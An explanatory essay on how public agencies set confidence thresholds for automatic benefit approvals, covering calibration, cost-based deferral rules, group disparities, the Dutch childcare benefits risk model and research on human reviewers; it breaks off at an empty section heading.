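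Approvals with higher confidence scores are often more likely to be correct, but many scores that rank applications well are poor estimates of how often approval is correct.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give an extreme example of overconfidence. They asked the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematics problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and to state a probability for each. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, the stated probabilities averaged 62%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10%. The ranking was still useful, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the scores to decide which problems to try first, but should not treat them as literal probabilities of success.

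An agency that sets a threshold of 0.95 is treating a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the applicant is eligible. If the scores only rank applications well, the agency can use them to decide which applications to approve first, but not what score is high enough for approval.

If 100 applications score 0.95 and five of the applicants are ineligible, the score is accurate but doesn't show which five. It also doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do, or whether the evidence behind the score is out of date. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a paper on financial fraud, Deng (2026) treats ordering cases and authorizing software to act on them as separate questions. In Deng's design, analysts continue to decide the cases in any score range that recent checks don't support, however high the scores are.

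### Testing calibration

Calibration is how closely scores match actual eligibility rates. Few applications have exactly the same score, so an agency has to test calibration by grouping scores into bands. It draws a random sample from the whole range of scores and has experienced caseworkers decide each case without seeing its score. Then it compares the average score in each band with the share of applicants the caseworkers found eligible. Sampling only deferred cases is not enough, because none of them scored above the threshold.

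The table shows what the invented agency would find if it could check every application perfectly.

| Score band | Applications | Average score | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 40,000 | 0.990 | 99% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 20,000 | 0.965 | 96% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 15,000 | 0.925 | 88% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 10,000 | 0.800 | 65% |
| Below 0.70 | 15,000 | 0.150 | 10% |

The scores are accurate above 0.95 but too high in all three bands below it. In the band from 0.90 to 0.95, 12% of applicants are ineligible, compared with the 7.5% expected from the scores.

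A common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and result, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Here it is 0.03, which a vendor could fairly describe as good. But the average is low mainly because 60,000 applications are in bands with almost no gap, and the agency already approves those. The gap in the band just below the threshold matters most, because the agency would extend approval to that band first if it wanted to approve more. The summary also depends on how the tester draws the bands, so an agency should ask for the whole table.

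It should also ask how many cases each row is based on. If caseworkers checked 50 applications in the band from 0.90 to 0.95 and found six ineligible applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the ineligible share would run from about 6% to 24%. That range includes the 7.5% implied by the scores, so the scores might still be accurate. If they checked 500 and found 60, the interval would run from about 9% to 15%, which would make 7.5% very unlikely.

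An agency can correct a badly calibrated score by replacing it with the frequency it observed, so that 0.925 becomes 0.88. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 0.90. Recalibration lowered this to 0.696, just under the threshold of 0.702, so the system deferred the question. Recalibration takes little effort and is worth doing, but it works only while new cases resemble the ones in the sample.

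### What happens when the threshold moves

Computer scientists call this design selective prediction. *Available Guardrails* (2026) defines the error at a threshold t as the probability that a decision is wrong given that its score is at least t. For the invented agency, this is the share of automatic approvals that are wrong.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrongful approvals | Average error | Error among the cases added by this step |
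|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 40% | 400 | 1.0% | |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1,200 | 2.0% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 75% | 3,000 | 4.0% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 6,500 | 7.6% | 35% |

A manager who had promised to keep the average error below 5% might lower the threshold to 0.90, since the system would then approve 75,000 applications with an average error of 4%. The system already approves 60,000 of these, so the decision is only about the other 15,000, of which 1,800, or 12%, would be wrongful approvals. The average looks acceptable because errors are rarer among the higher-confidence cases. Anyone who approves a change of threshold should therefore see the last column of this table. Wisconsin's managers could not work out those figures from a projected error rate for a whole batch.

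Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that this is not guaranteed. Forged pay stubs, for example, may be more legible and consistent than genuine ones. If fraudulent applications clustered at a confidence score of 0.99, a stricter threshold would remove honest applicants from automatic approval and keep the forgeries.

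### The cost rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow with a 1970 rule for choosing the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version: if declining to decide is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the software should decide only when it is more than 80% sure.

For benefits, let p be the calibrated probability that an applicant is eligible, L the cost of a wrongful approval and c the cost of a review. Automatic approval has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. If caseworkers never make mistakes, a review costs c and nothing more. The agency should therefore approve automatically when

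(1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

If a wrongful approval costs €1,000 and a review costs €50, the threshold is 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95.

Caseworkers miss some wrongful approvals. If they catch 70%, a review costs €50 plus the expected cost of the 30% they miss. The agency then compares (1 − p) × €1,000 with €50 + 0.3 × (1 − p) × €1,000. The two are equal when 1 − p is 50/700, or about 7.1%, so the threshold falls to about 0.93.

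The threshold depends on what one assumes about reviewers' mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* assumes that a fixed share of reviewed items stays wrong, whatever their score, and subtracts that share from the threshold. If 1% stays wrong, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.94. Under either assumption, worse reviewing justifies more automation. The arithmetic is correct, but an agency whose caseworkers miss 30% of errors should find out whether they have enough time for each file before it automates more approvals.

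The costs affect the threshold even more than the reviewers do. For a single heating grant of €100, the same €50 review gives a threshold of 0.50, so the system would pay people who were barely more likely than not to qualify. If the agency takes 14 months to notice that it is wrongly paying a family €300 a month, the mistake costs €4,200 and the threshold rises to about 0.99. If it notices after three months, the mistake costs €900 and the threshold is about 0.94. An agency that finds its mistakes sooner can therefore justify approving more applications automatically.

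Of the 15,000 applications scored between 0.90 and 0.95, 1,800 are from ineligible applicants. Approving the whole group automatically would cost €1.8 million, while reviewing it would cost €1.29 million, counting the mistakes caseworkers miss. Lowering the threshold to include this group would therefore waste about €510,000 a year. If the agency relied on the scores, it would expect only 1,125 wrongful approvals. Automatic approval would then appear to cost €1.125 million and review €1.088 million, a difference of about €37,000. The calibration gap of 4.5 percentage points therefore accounts for nearly all of the €510,000.

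*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) states the same condition, that its cost rule applies only as far as the estimated probabilities are accurate and calibrated. This is slightly less demanding than it sounds, because the rule only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. If an application scores 0.99, the decision is the same whether it is really 97% or 99.9% likely to be right, as long as both figures are above the threshold.

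### What the rule leaves out

Caseworkers sometimes refuse people who qualify, but the simple rule assumes that a review can only prevent mistakes. Of the 15,000 applicants between 0.90 and 0.95, 13,200 are eligible. If caseworkers wrongly refused 2% of them, 264 people would lose their benefit. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs €2,000, because the applicant goes without food money and may have to appeal. That adds €528,000 to the cost of review, which is more than the €510,000 it was supposed to save. With this cost included, the threshold falls from 0.93 to about 0.88.

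So a plausible assumption about wrongful refusals is enough to reverse the decision. The €2,000 figure is invented, and a real agency would have trouble estimating one. But leaving the figure out means valuing a wrongful refusal at zero, which is certainly too low.

The calculation also leaves out waiting time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait, and counts the delay each check causes for everything else in the queue. By this reasoning, an agency with a long backlog should accept a lower threshold than one with idle caseworkers. Wisconsin did roughly this with its unemployment holds, accepting more mistakes when its backlog was at its worst.

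Many agencies will start from the number of files their staff can read. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as a question of how best to use a fixed review budget. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that the agency should then review the cases where a review saves most, and that each addition to the budget saves less than the one before. If its caseworkers caught every wrongful approval, the invented agency would prevent 35 per 100 files reviewed with confidence scores between 0.70 and 0.90, 12 between 0.90 and 0.95, and 4 between 0.95 and 0.98.

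A fixed budget can also change the threshold, even if nobody has decided to accept more mistakes. If applications rose by 10% and the agency still had staff to review only 40,000 files, it would have to automatically approve another 4,000 applications scoring below 0.95. At a 12% error rate, that would add 480 wrongful approvals. Managers should know they are making this trade, since they may be able to hire more staff instead.

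### When a system should decide about a kidney

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, applied a cost rule to a much graver decision: whether to offer a donated kidney out of order. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were not transplanted. The organizations that place kidneys offer each one to compatible patients in a ranked order, and the organ deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. Offering it out of order may save it but bypasses people higher on the list.

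The researchers trained models to estimate the probability that a kidney would be accepted within the first 100 offers. They gave a weight of 1 to the error of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order, and 0.5 to the error of bypassing patients unnecessarily. These weights give a threshold of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Kidneys above it stay in the normal order, while those below it become candidates for faster placement.

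They then added a safeguard that a plain threshold lacks. Two models with readable rules sorted the kidneys into groups, and each group's probability came with a 99% confidence interval. A model could recommend an action only if the whole interval was on one side of two thirds. One group's interval was 0.918 to 0.939, so its kidneys stayed in the normal order. Another's was 0.486 to 0.710, which includes two thirds, so the model abstained. The system decided a case if both models recommended the same action, or if one recommended an action and the other abstained, and it deferred the rest.

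On 21,574 test kidneys, the system decided 93.5% and deferred 6.5%.

| Outcome | Share of kidneys | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models recommended the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the decision tree recommended an action | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the other set of rules recommended an action | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 70.4%, by a stand-in for the reviewer |

The system did worst on cases it decided using only one model instead of deferring them. These were some of the hardest cases. The more complex model that stood in for a human reviewer got only about 65% of them right, compared with 70.4% of the deferred cases. Requiring both models to agree would have raised the share of kidneys deferred from 6.5% to 20.6% and lowered the average cost of the system's decisions by about 5%. The study can't show whether transplant staff would have done better, because no person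 reviewed the deferred cases.

The table also shows that 15% of the decisions were wrong even where both models agreed. A narrow confidence interval means that the models estimate a group's average well, and therefore which action is better for the group as a whole, but that action can still be wrong for an individual kidney.

Benefits agencies could also use the kidney rule. Suppose the invented agency checked 1,000 applications with confidence scores between 0.95 and 0.98 and found 40 ineligible applicants. The observed error rate of 4% is below the 5% that the simple cost rule allows, but the 99% interval runs from about 2.7% to 5.9%. The agency would therefore keep reviewing applications in this band until the upper end of the interval fell below 5%. If it found 200 ineligible applicants among 5,000, the upper end would be 4.8%, and the system could start approving applications in the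 band automatically.

Because past decisions can be mistaken, Pollack and colleagues also had an AI agent compare the system's 113 rules with medical research. The agent suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. The test was exploratory, and clinicians would have to check the suggestions. But a small team can examine 113 readable rules, which is a good reason for an agency to prefer such models if they are nearly as accurate as less readable ones.

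### Overconfident models

Agencies can increasingly ask a language model to read a file and state how confident it is. The evidence suggests that they shouldn't use that number without adjusting it.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on how difficult the question was. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, and the true probability was about 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%.

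If benefit applications follow the same pattern, the system will be underconfident about a salaried employee with one pay stub and overconfident about someone with three part-time jobs and rental income. Its mistakes would then be concentrated in the files that most need a caseworker. Nobody has shown this for benefits, but an agency can check by testing calibration separately for simple and complicated files.

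The models also tended to give round numbers. In the same lifespan test, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from models that reason step by step. Many applications may therefore score exactly 0.95. Whether the system approves "0.95 and above" or only "above 0.95" could affect thousands of people, and a programmer might make that choice without noticing.

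Some models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. But five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and the worst calibrated was one of Google's most recent models. The comparison with people is weak because it relies on one volunteer, who had a minute per question.

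A model can therefore be well calibrated, but neither its accuracy nor its release date reliably indicates whether it is. An agency has to test the exact model it will use on its own applications, and test it again whenever the vendor updates it.

### Changes in who applies

A well-calibrated score can become inaccurate from one year to the next. On test data, the kidney models matched the results with an average gap of about one percentage point or less, but the test kidneys came from the same years as the training kidneys. The share of kidneys accepted within 100 offers fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025, so a model calibrated only on the earlier years would probably have greatly overestimated acceptance in the later ones. The main models include the year as an input, which helps account for past changes but not future ones.

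Benefits agencies regularly face such changes. A factory may close, and thousands of people with unfamiliar severance payments apply at once. A new law may tighten eligibility for a benefit, while a model trained on earlier decisions keeps giving high scores to people who no longer qualify. An agency knows the date of a legal change in advance, so it can suspend automatic approval for the affected cases until it has tested the scores under the new rules.

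Most changes don't happen on a known date. Deng proves that no amount of old evidence can establish today's error rate without an assumption about how fast the rate can change. In the proof, two situations have identical records up to now, but the current automatic decisions whose results are still unknown are all right in one and all wrong in the other.

An agency therefore has to make an assumption, and Deng proposes stating it openly and adding a margin for the age of the evidence. If the hypothetical agency assumes that its error rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points a month, and its checks are on average five months old, it should add one percentage point to the 2% it measured. The assumption may be wrong, but stating it lets other people see and challenge it.

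### One threshold, different groups

The average error can also hide large differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 15,000 of the invented agency's applicants are self-employed.

| | Applicants | Approved automatically | Wrongful approvals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 15,000 | 6,000 (40%) | 390 | 6.5% |
| Everyone else | 85,000 | 54,000 (64%) | 810 | 1.5% |

The overall error rate is still 2%. But self-employed people are less likely to get a quick approval, and those who do are over four times as likely to be ineligible, which could leave them in debt. Reviewing these 6,000 approvals would cost €300,000 and prevent €390,000 in losses if caseworkers caught every mistake.

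*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found such differences in all five of the image and text datasets it studied. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy every time, but the groups that were already doing well gained the most. In one language task, raising it until the model decided only half the cases increased accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a task about hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the model was wrong about that group more often when it was more confident.

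A natural remedy is to give each group its own threshold, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) recommends it wherever reliability for the worst-off group matters. Rafe and Das (2026) had less success with it in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*. They predicted a range of survey answers for each of 4,591 Americans, aiming to include the person's true answer 90% of the time. The ranges met that target overall, but the success rate differed by an average of 13.5 percentage points between the best and worst of 12 groups defined by race and education. Using a separate threshold for each group widened the gap to 14.7 points.

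This is probably because some groups were tiny. The smallest had about 32 people to set a cutoff from, so chance strongly affected its cutoff. When the researchers moved the small groups' cutoffs toward the common one, the difference was 13.3 points, barely better than with a single cutoff.

A benefits agency with thousands of checked cases from self-employed people could reasonably set a separate threshold for them. For small groups, it would do better to send more cases to caseworkers until it has enough evidence to set one. This would make those groups wait longer, and according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), their cases already tend to be deferred most often. Separate thresholds by ethnicity or sex would also carry legal risks that thresholds by type of income do not.

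If the agency sets a higher threshold for self-employed people, fewer of them get money they may have to pay back, but more of them wait. Only a better model or better information about their income can reduce both problems. Jones and colleagues found that when they trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups from the start, raising the threshold helped every group.

### Confident mistakes on unusual cases

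An automated system may not detect that a case is outside its competence, and even if it detects high uncertainty, it won't pass the case to a person unless someone has designed it to. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, lists the belief that systems will flag unusual cases and hand them over as a common false assumption about automated decisions.

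One dataset that Jones and colleagues used shows how such mistakes can arise. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It will then tend to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet.

A benefits model can take similar shortcuts. A fisherman who earns most of his income in summer might apply in February with three neat pay stubs showing very little. If the benefit depends on annual income, he may not qualify. But his file looks like that of a low-paid employee, so it might score 0.99 and be approved automatically even if the threshold were raised to 0.98.

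An agency needs separate rules that send such cases to a caseworker whatever their score. The EDPS suggests two triggers for a welfare system: income records that conflict with what the applicant declared, and signs of hardship that the documents don't cover. The agency could add seasonal occupations, missing fields and combinations of answers that rarely or never appeared in the training data. It could also ask caseworkers what to include, because they know which files tend to look simpler than they are.

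### Who sets the threshold

Lowering the invented agency's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would take a one-line change to a configuration file. Caseworkers would no longer review the 15,000 applications scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. Of those applicants, 13,200 are eligible and would get their money sooner, while 1,800 are ineligible and would be wrongly approved. Caseworkers would have 25,000 files to review instead of 40,000, and the share from ineligible people would rise from 47% to 68%.

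Choosing the threshold is a decision about who gets the agency's attention, and data analysts have no special authority to make it. They can measure calibration and estimate how many mistakes each threshold would let through, but they can't determine whether a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful approval or how long a family can reasonably wait. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* requires costs and reviewers' error rates to be estimated or set "through a documented policy process". Deng similarly has the people responsible for risk set the limits, while operational staff supply the scores, the rate of checking and the workload.

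The official who answers for the benefit should therefore set the threshold, and sign a record of the decision that someone outside the technical team can follow. It should include:

- the calibration table, with the number and age of the checked cases in each band
- the expected wrongful approvals, in people and in money, overall and among the cases added by the change
- the assumed costs of a wrongful approval, a wrongful refusal and a review, and who chose them
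- the error rate and coverage for each large group of applicants
- the rules that send a case to a caseworker regardless of its score
- the model version, and a date by which the threshold expires unless someone renews it.

A model update can change what a score means. If a new version gives 0.96 to applications that used to get 0.92, the agency has in effect lowered its threshold, even though the setting is still 0.95. The agency should therefore treat every update as a new threshold decision.

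An agency has a reasonable case for keeping the model's inputs and detailed rules secret, since fraudsters who know what raises a score can tailor their applications. Publishing the error rates, the assumed costs and the reasons for the threshold gives fraudsters very little help, and applicants and legislators need this information to judge whether the agency made a fair choice.

Raising the threshold in an emergency should be easier than lowering it. A supervisor who sees errors rising should be able to raise it to 0.98 the same day. That would send another 20,000 files a year to caseworkers, who can read only 40,000. The official in charge would soon have to find more staff, limit the higher threshold to the cases causing the errors, or accept a longer wait.

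## Reviewing the cases the system does not approve

The threshold also affects the decisions that people still make. Caseworkers at the invented agency know that every application they review scored below the threshold. Only 53% of these applicants are eligible, compared with 80% of all applicants, so caseworkers have some reason to be suspicious, but they also end up suspecting the 21,200 people in this group who are eligible.

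### How much a deferral reveals

The figure of 53% hides large differences between the deferred cases.

| Score | Deferred cases | Eligible people | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 15,000 | 13,200 | 88% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 10,000 | 6,500 | 65% |
| Below 0.70 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 10% |
| All deferred cases | 40,000 | 21,200 | 53% |

Most of the eligible people the system does not approve scored just below the threshold. Applicants in that band are more likely to be eligible than the average applicant, so a caseworker would be wrong to treat their deferral as evidence against them. Among the applicants with the lowest scores, 1,500 are eligible but nine out of ten are not, so a caseworker who has just refused nine in a row may not look closely at the next application.

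Caseworkers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a wage record names a different employer from the pay stub, and the system deferred the case only for that reason. The caseworker notices the mismatch and lowers her estimate that the applicant is eligible from 80% to 53%. This multiplies the odds by 0.28, from 4:1 to about 1.13:1. If she then treats the deferral as a second warning of the same strength, she multiplies the odds by 0.28 again and lowers her estimate to 24%, although she has learned nothing new.

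### The Dutch risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, used a machine-learning model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. The agency paid these benefits in advance and wanted to find mistakes before they grew into large debts.

The junior minister responsible, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), told parliament that each month, before the agency paid, the model gave every pending decision a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. The agency sent the highest-scoring files to caseworkers, and the number depended on how much time they had. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in its 2020 investigation *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that staff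 in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below it. This procedure closely resembles the invented agency's design, except that a high score meant risk rather than confidence.

The agency trained the model on thousands of applications that caseworkers had found correct or incorrect. Over the years these came to include applications the model itself had selected, so it was learning partly from its own selections and from how strictly caseworkers had treated them. The agency also used some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this problem.

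Among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit, the overrepresented groups included single parents, families with incomes below €20,000, and people without Dutch nationality. A later analysis by the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) found a similar pattern among about 79,000 people whose applications staff checked between 2014 and 2019. This is partly because people with low incomes receive the highest benefits, so mistakes in their applications involve more money. But the model also raised the score of anyone who wasn't Dutch. The agency removed this indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019, when it no longer predicted much. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality because it showed how long someone had been in the country.

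Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The agency permanently shut down the model in July 2020 because it didn't meet GDPR requirements.

### What the Dutch caseworkers knew

The caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so the score itself could not sway them. But the files went to a supervision team, whose members could still infer that something had raised an alarm, even though they didn't know what it was.

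If the system gives no reason for not approving a case, a caseworker can't resolve the specific doubt and release the payment. The Dutch staff checked each selected application against all the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. If the applicant didn't send them, or the agency lost them, the agency could wrongly cut the benefit. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. People who already received a benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

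Until the end of 2019, the agency also applied the law very strictly. A caseworker could stop childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or the parents hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution. The model selected people who were more likely to have made a mistake, and even a small mistake could cost them a lot of money.

### What followed for the people selected

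The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications and that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. Staff left the benefit unchanged or raised it in at least 30% of cases, which suggests that they weren't simply confirming the model's selection. But the high share of cuts doesn't prove that the model worked, because the rules were so strict that staff could find grounds to cut a benefit even when a fair-minded person wouldn't say the applicant had claimed too much.

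The agency compared 1,200 of the selected people's files with 1,200 files from other checks to find out whether the selected people got harsher treatment. Two outside professors validated the work. The results were mostly similar, but caseworkers phoned applicants or third parties in 140 of the files selected by the model and 83 of the others. In both groups, staff often failed to send reminders. Of 221 childcare applicants in the model's group who hadn't fully answered a request for information, only 71 got a reminder, although the law required one before the agency could stop the benefit.

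After a check, a caseworker could mark a person so that every later application or change also went to manual review. Staff did this more often in childcare files selected by the model (233 of 600) than in the comparison group (186 of 600). A single high score could therefore lead to a series of checks, although staff rarely asked for new documents at the next one.

The agency concluded that it had no evidence of harsher treatment. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the comparison files also came from people whom the agency had labeled as high risk, either because they received large sums or because a caseworker had marked them earlier. The study therefore compares two suspected groups, so it can't show whether suspicion made caseworkers harsher than they would have been with an ordinary application, which is the risk with deferred cases. The comparison group for rent benefit was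 also unsuitable, because many of those applications got no manual check.

Applicants' objections give some idea of how reliable the decisions were. In the childcare sample from the model, 67 of 600 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so their success rate is a poor guide to the other 533 cases. But the 46 successful challenges show that human review under these conditions could produce many wrong decisions.

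A team screening for fraud also received the scores and could pass them on to investigators. When the Dutch State Secretary for Finance learned this, he had to correct an earlier statement to parliament. A score that an agency hides from caseworkers can still influence decisions if colleagues elsewhere use it for another purpose.

The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the agency wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the recovery organization has recognized about 5,500 as victims. The parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening) blamed all three branches of the state for being blind to people and the law. A better model would not have fixed that. The agency correctly maintained throughout that the model made no decisions because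 an employee always did, but having an employee decide protected very few people.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Researchers can't use the Dutch files to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the rules, but they can do so with experiments that vary only what the software recommends.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the EU's Joint Research Centre. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests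 before fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

This is strong evidence against relying on reviewers to correct a discriminatory model. If the invented agency's scores are too low for self-employed people, its caseworkers probably won't notice and compensate. The experiment is less informative about how they would treat a deferred case, because the system sends them the file without a recommendation.

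Research on public officials is more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no automation bias in any of them. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert, though they may have trusted both too much. In an experiment with 904 people, the researchers found selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. They did not find this effect when they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. The repeat took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

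Selective adherence is a more specific danger for a benefits agency than general trust in machines. A caseworker might dismiss the deferral of a retired teacher as a computer error but take the deferral of a recent immigrant seriously. Her overall approval rate could look normal even if one group received most of the wrongful refusals.

People can also catch a system's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they could form their own view from the caller's report and the family's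 records.

The main condition for useful review may be that the caseworker has evidence beyond the software's summary. If she has the pay stubs, the applicant's explanation and a telephone, she can find out that the software misread a figure. If she has only the summary, her check is unlikely to add much.

### The UK's test on Universal Credit claims

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is running a live test in 2026 of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. In a review, staff ask for evidence, look for changes that the claimant hasn't reported, and correct the claim where necessary. The DWP says this is not a fraud investigation. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect the wider review program to reach millions of claimants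 in the coming years.

The known safeguard is that at least one caseworker examines each claim that the department's risk models flag. The Dutch agency had this safeguard too, so having it is very little evidence that oversight is meaningful. To judge the test, an outsider would need to know what the caseworker sees, whether some claims are chosen for review at random, and how often reviews find nothing wrong in each group of claimants. Unlike applicants whose claims are deferred, the claimants under review are already receiving money, but people in either group can feel accused when asked for bank statements.

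The department has more experience with an older model. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that assesses the fraud risk of requests for advance payments before the department pays them. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model dates from 2021 and was still in use in April 2026. It quotes Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs parliament's Public Accounts Committee, as saying that departments must be upfront about machine learning if they want public confidence. For the new test, that should include publishing the results for randomly selected claims beside those for the claims the model chose.

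### Whether to show the score

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has used its experience to create a tool for designers. It published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and announced the final version in July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The tool is meant to help organizations ensure that a person has a real part in a decision, so that the decision isn't solely automated. It consists mostly of questions for an organization to ask itself about people, technology and design, process, and governance.

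According to the draft, people anchor on whatever they see first. In research it cites, reviewers more readily judged someone to be a risk when a risk score was on the screen. Showing a score in red can also suggest fraud that nobody has established. A bare number such as 0.5 means little to a reviewer who doesn't know what produced it or how it compares with other scores.

At the invented agency, a visible score would help some applicants and harm others. A caseworker who sees a score of 0.93 and knows what it means will realize that the applicant is probably eligible. If she sees 0.15, she may refuse one of the 1,500 eligible people in the bottom band without reading the whole case. Hiding the score protects these people but leaves the 13,200 near the threshold under the suspicion that comes with any deferral.

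The agency can get most of both benefits by having the caseworker first record a decision without seeing the score. If she decides to refuse an application that scored 0.90 or more, the system sends the file to a colleague to read before the refusal goes out, so the score can only help the applicant.

This second reading would be cheap. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost calculation, caseworkers would make 1,260 correct refusals and 264 wrongful ones in that band. At €50 per file, a second reading of all 1,524 costs about €76,000. If it reverses only half of the wrongful refusals, each of which would have cost the applicant €2,000, it prevents €264,000 of harm. The second reader will also reverse some correct refusals, but at €1,000 each, it would take 188 such reversals to cancel the net gain.

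### Whether to give reasons

A reason is more useful to a caseworker than a score. If she reads "The pay stub and the wage record name different employers", she knows what to check and may settle it with one phone call. The Dutch agency came to the same conclusion. In September 2021 it decided to try a replacement model on 500 rent benefit applications, using fixed indicators such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. Caseworkers knew why the system had selected an application, and they told the applicant.

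Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) goes further and expects the official to know how the automated selection works. Training can teach caseworkers which data the model uses, for which applicants it is less accurate, and what a deferral does and doesn't mean, even if the score is hidden in individual cases.

Showing caseworkers why the system did not approve a case can draw their attention away from other issues. A caseworker who resolves a mismatch between employers may approve the case without noticing that the applicant forgot to claim a childcare deduction. The draft tool includes a question about whether reviewers consider all relevant information, including facts that the algorithm never had. In one of its examples, software may treat an empty address field as suspicious, but a person can find out that the applicant has a protected address. An agency should therefore present the reason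 as a question next to the ordinary eligibility form and have the caseworker complete both.

Reasons for deferring a case need more care when they come from a learned model than when they come from fixed rules. If a fixed rule defers a case because a document is missing, the missing document is the actual reason. An explanation of a learned model's score often simplifies many small influences, so a caseworker who takes it literally could investigate the wrong problem. If the agency can't produce reliable explanations, it would do better to list the discrepancies in the file and say nothing about the model.

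### Whether to mix in random cases

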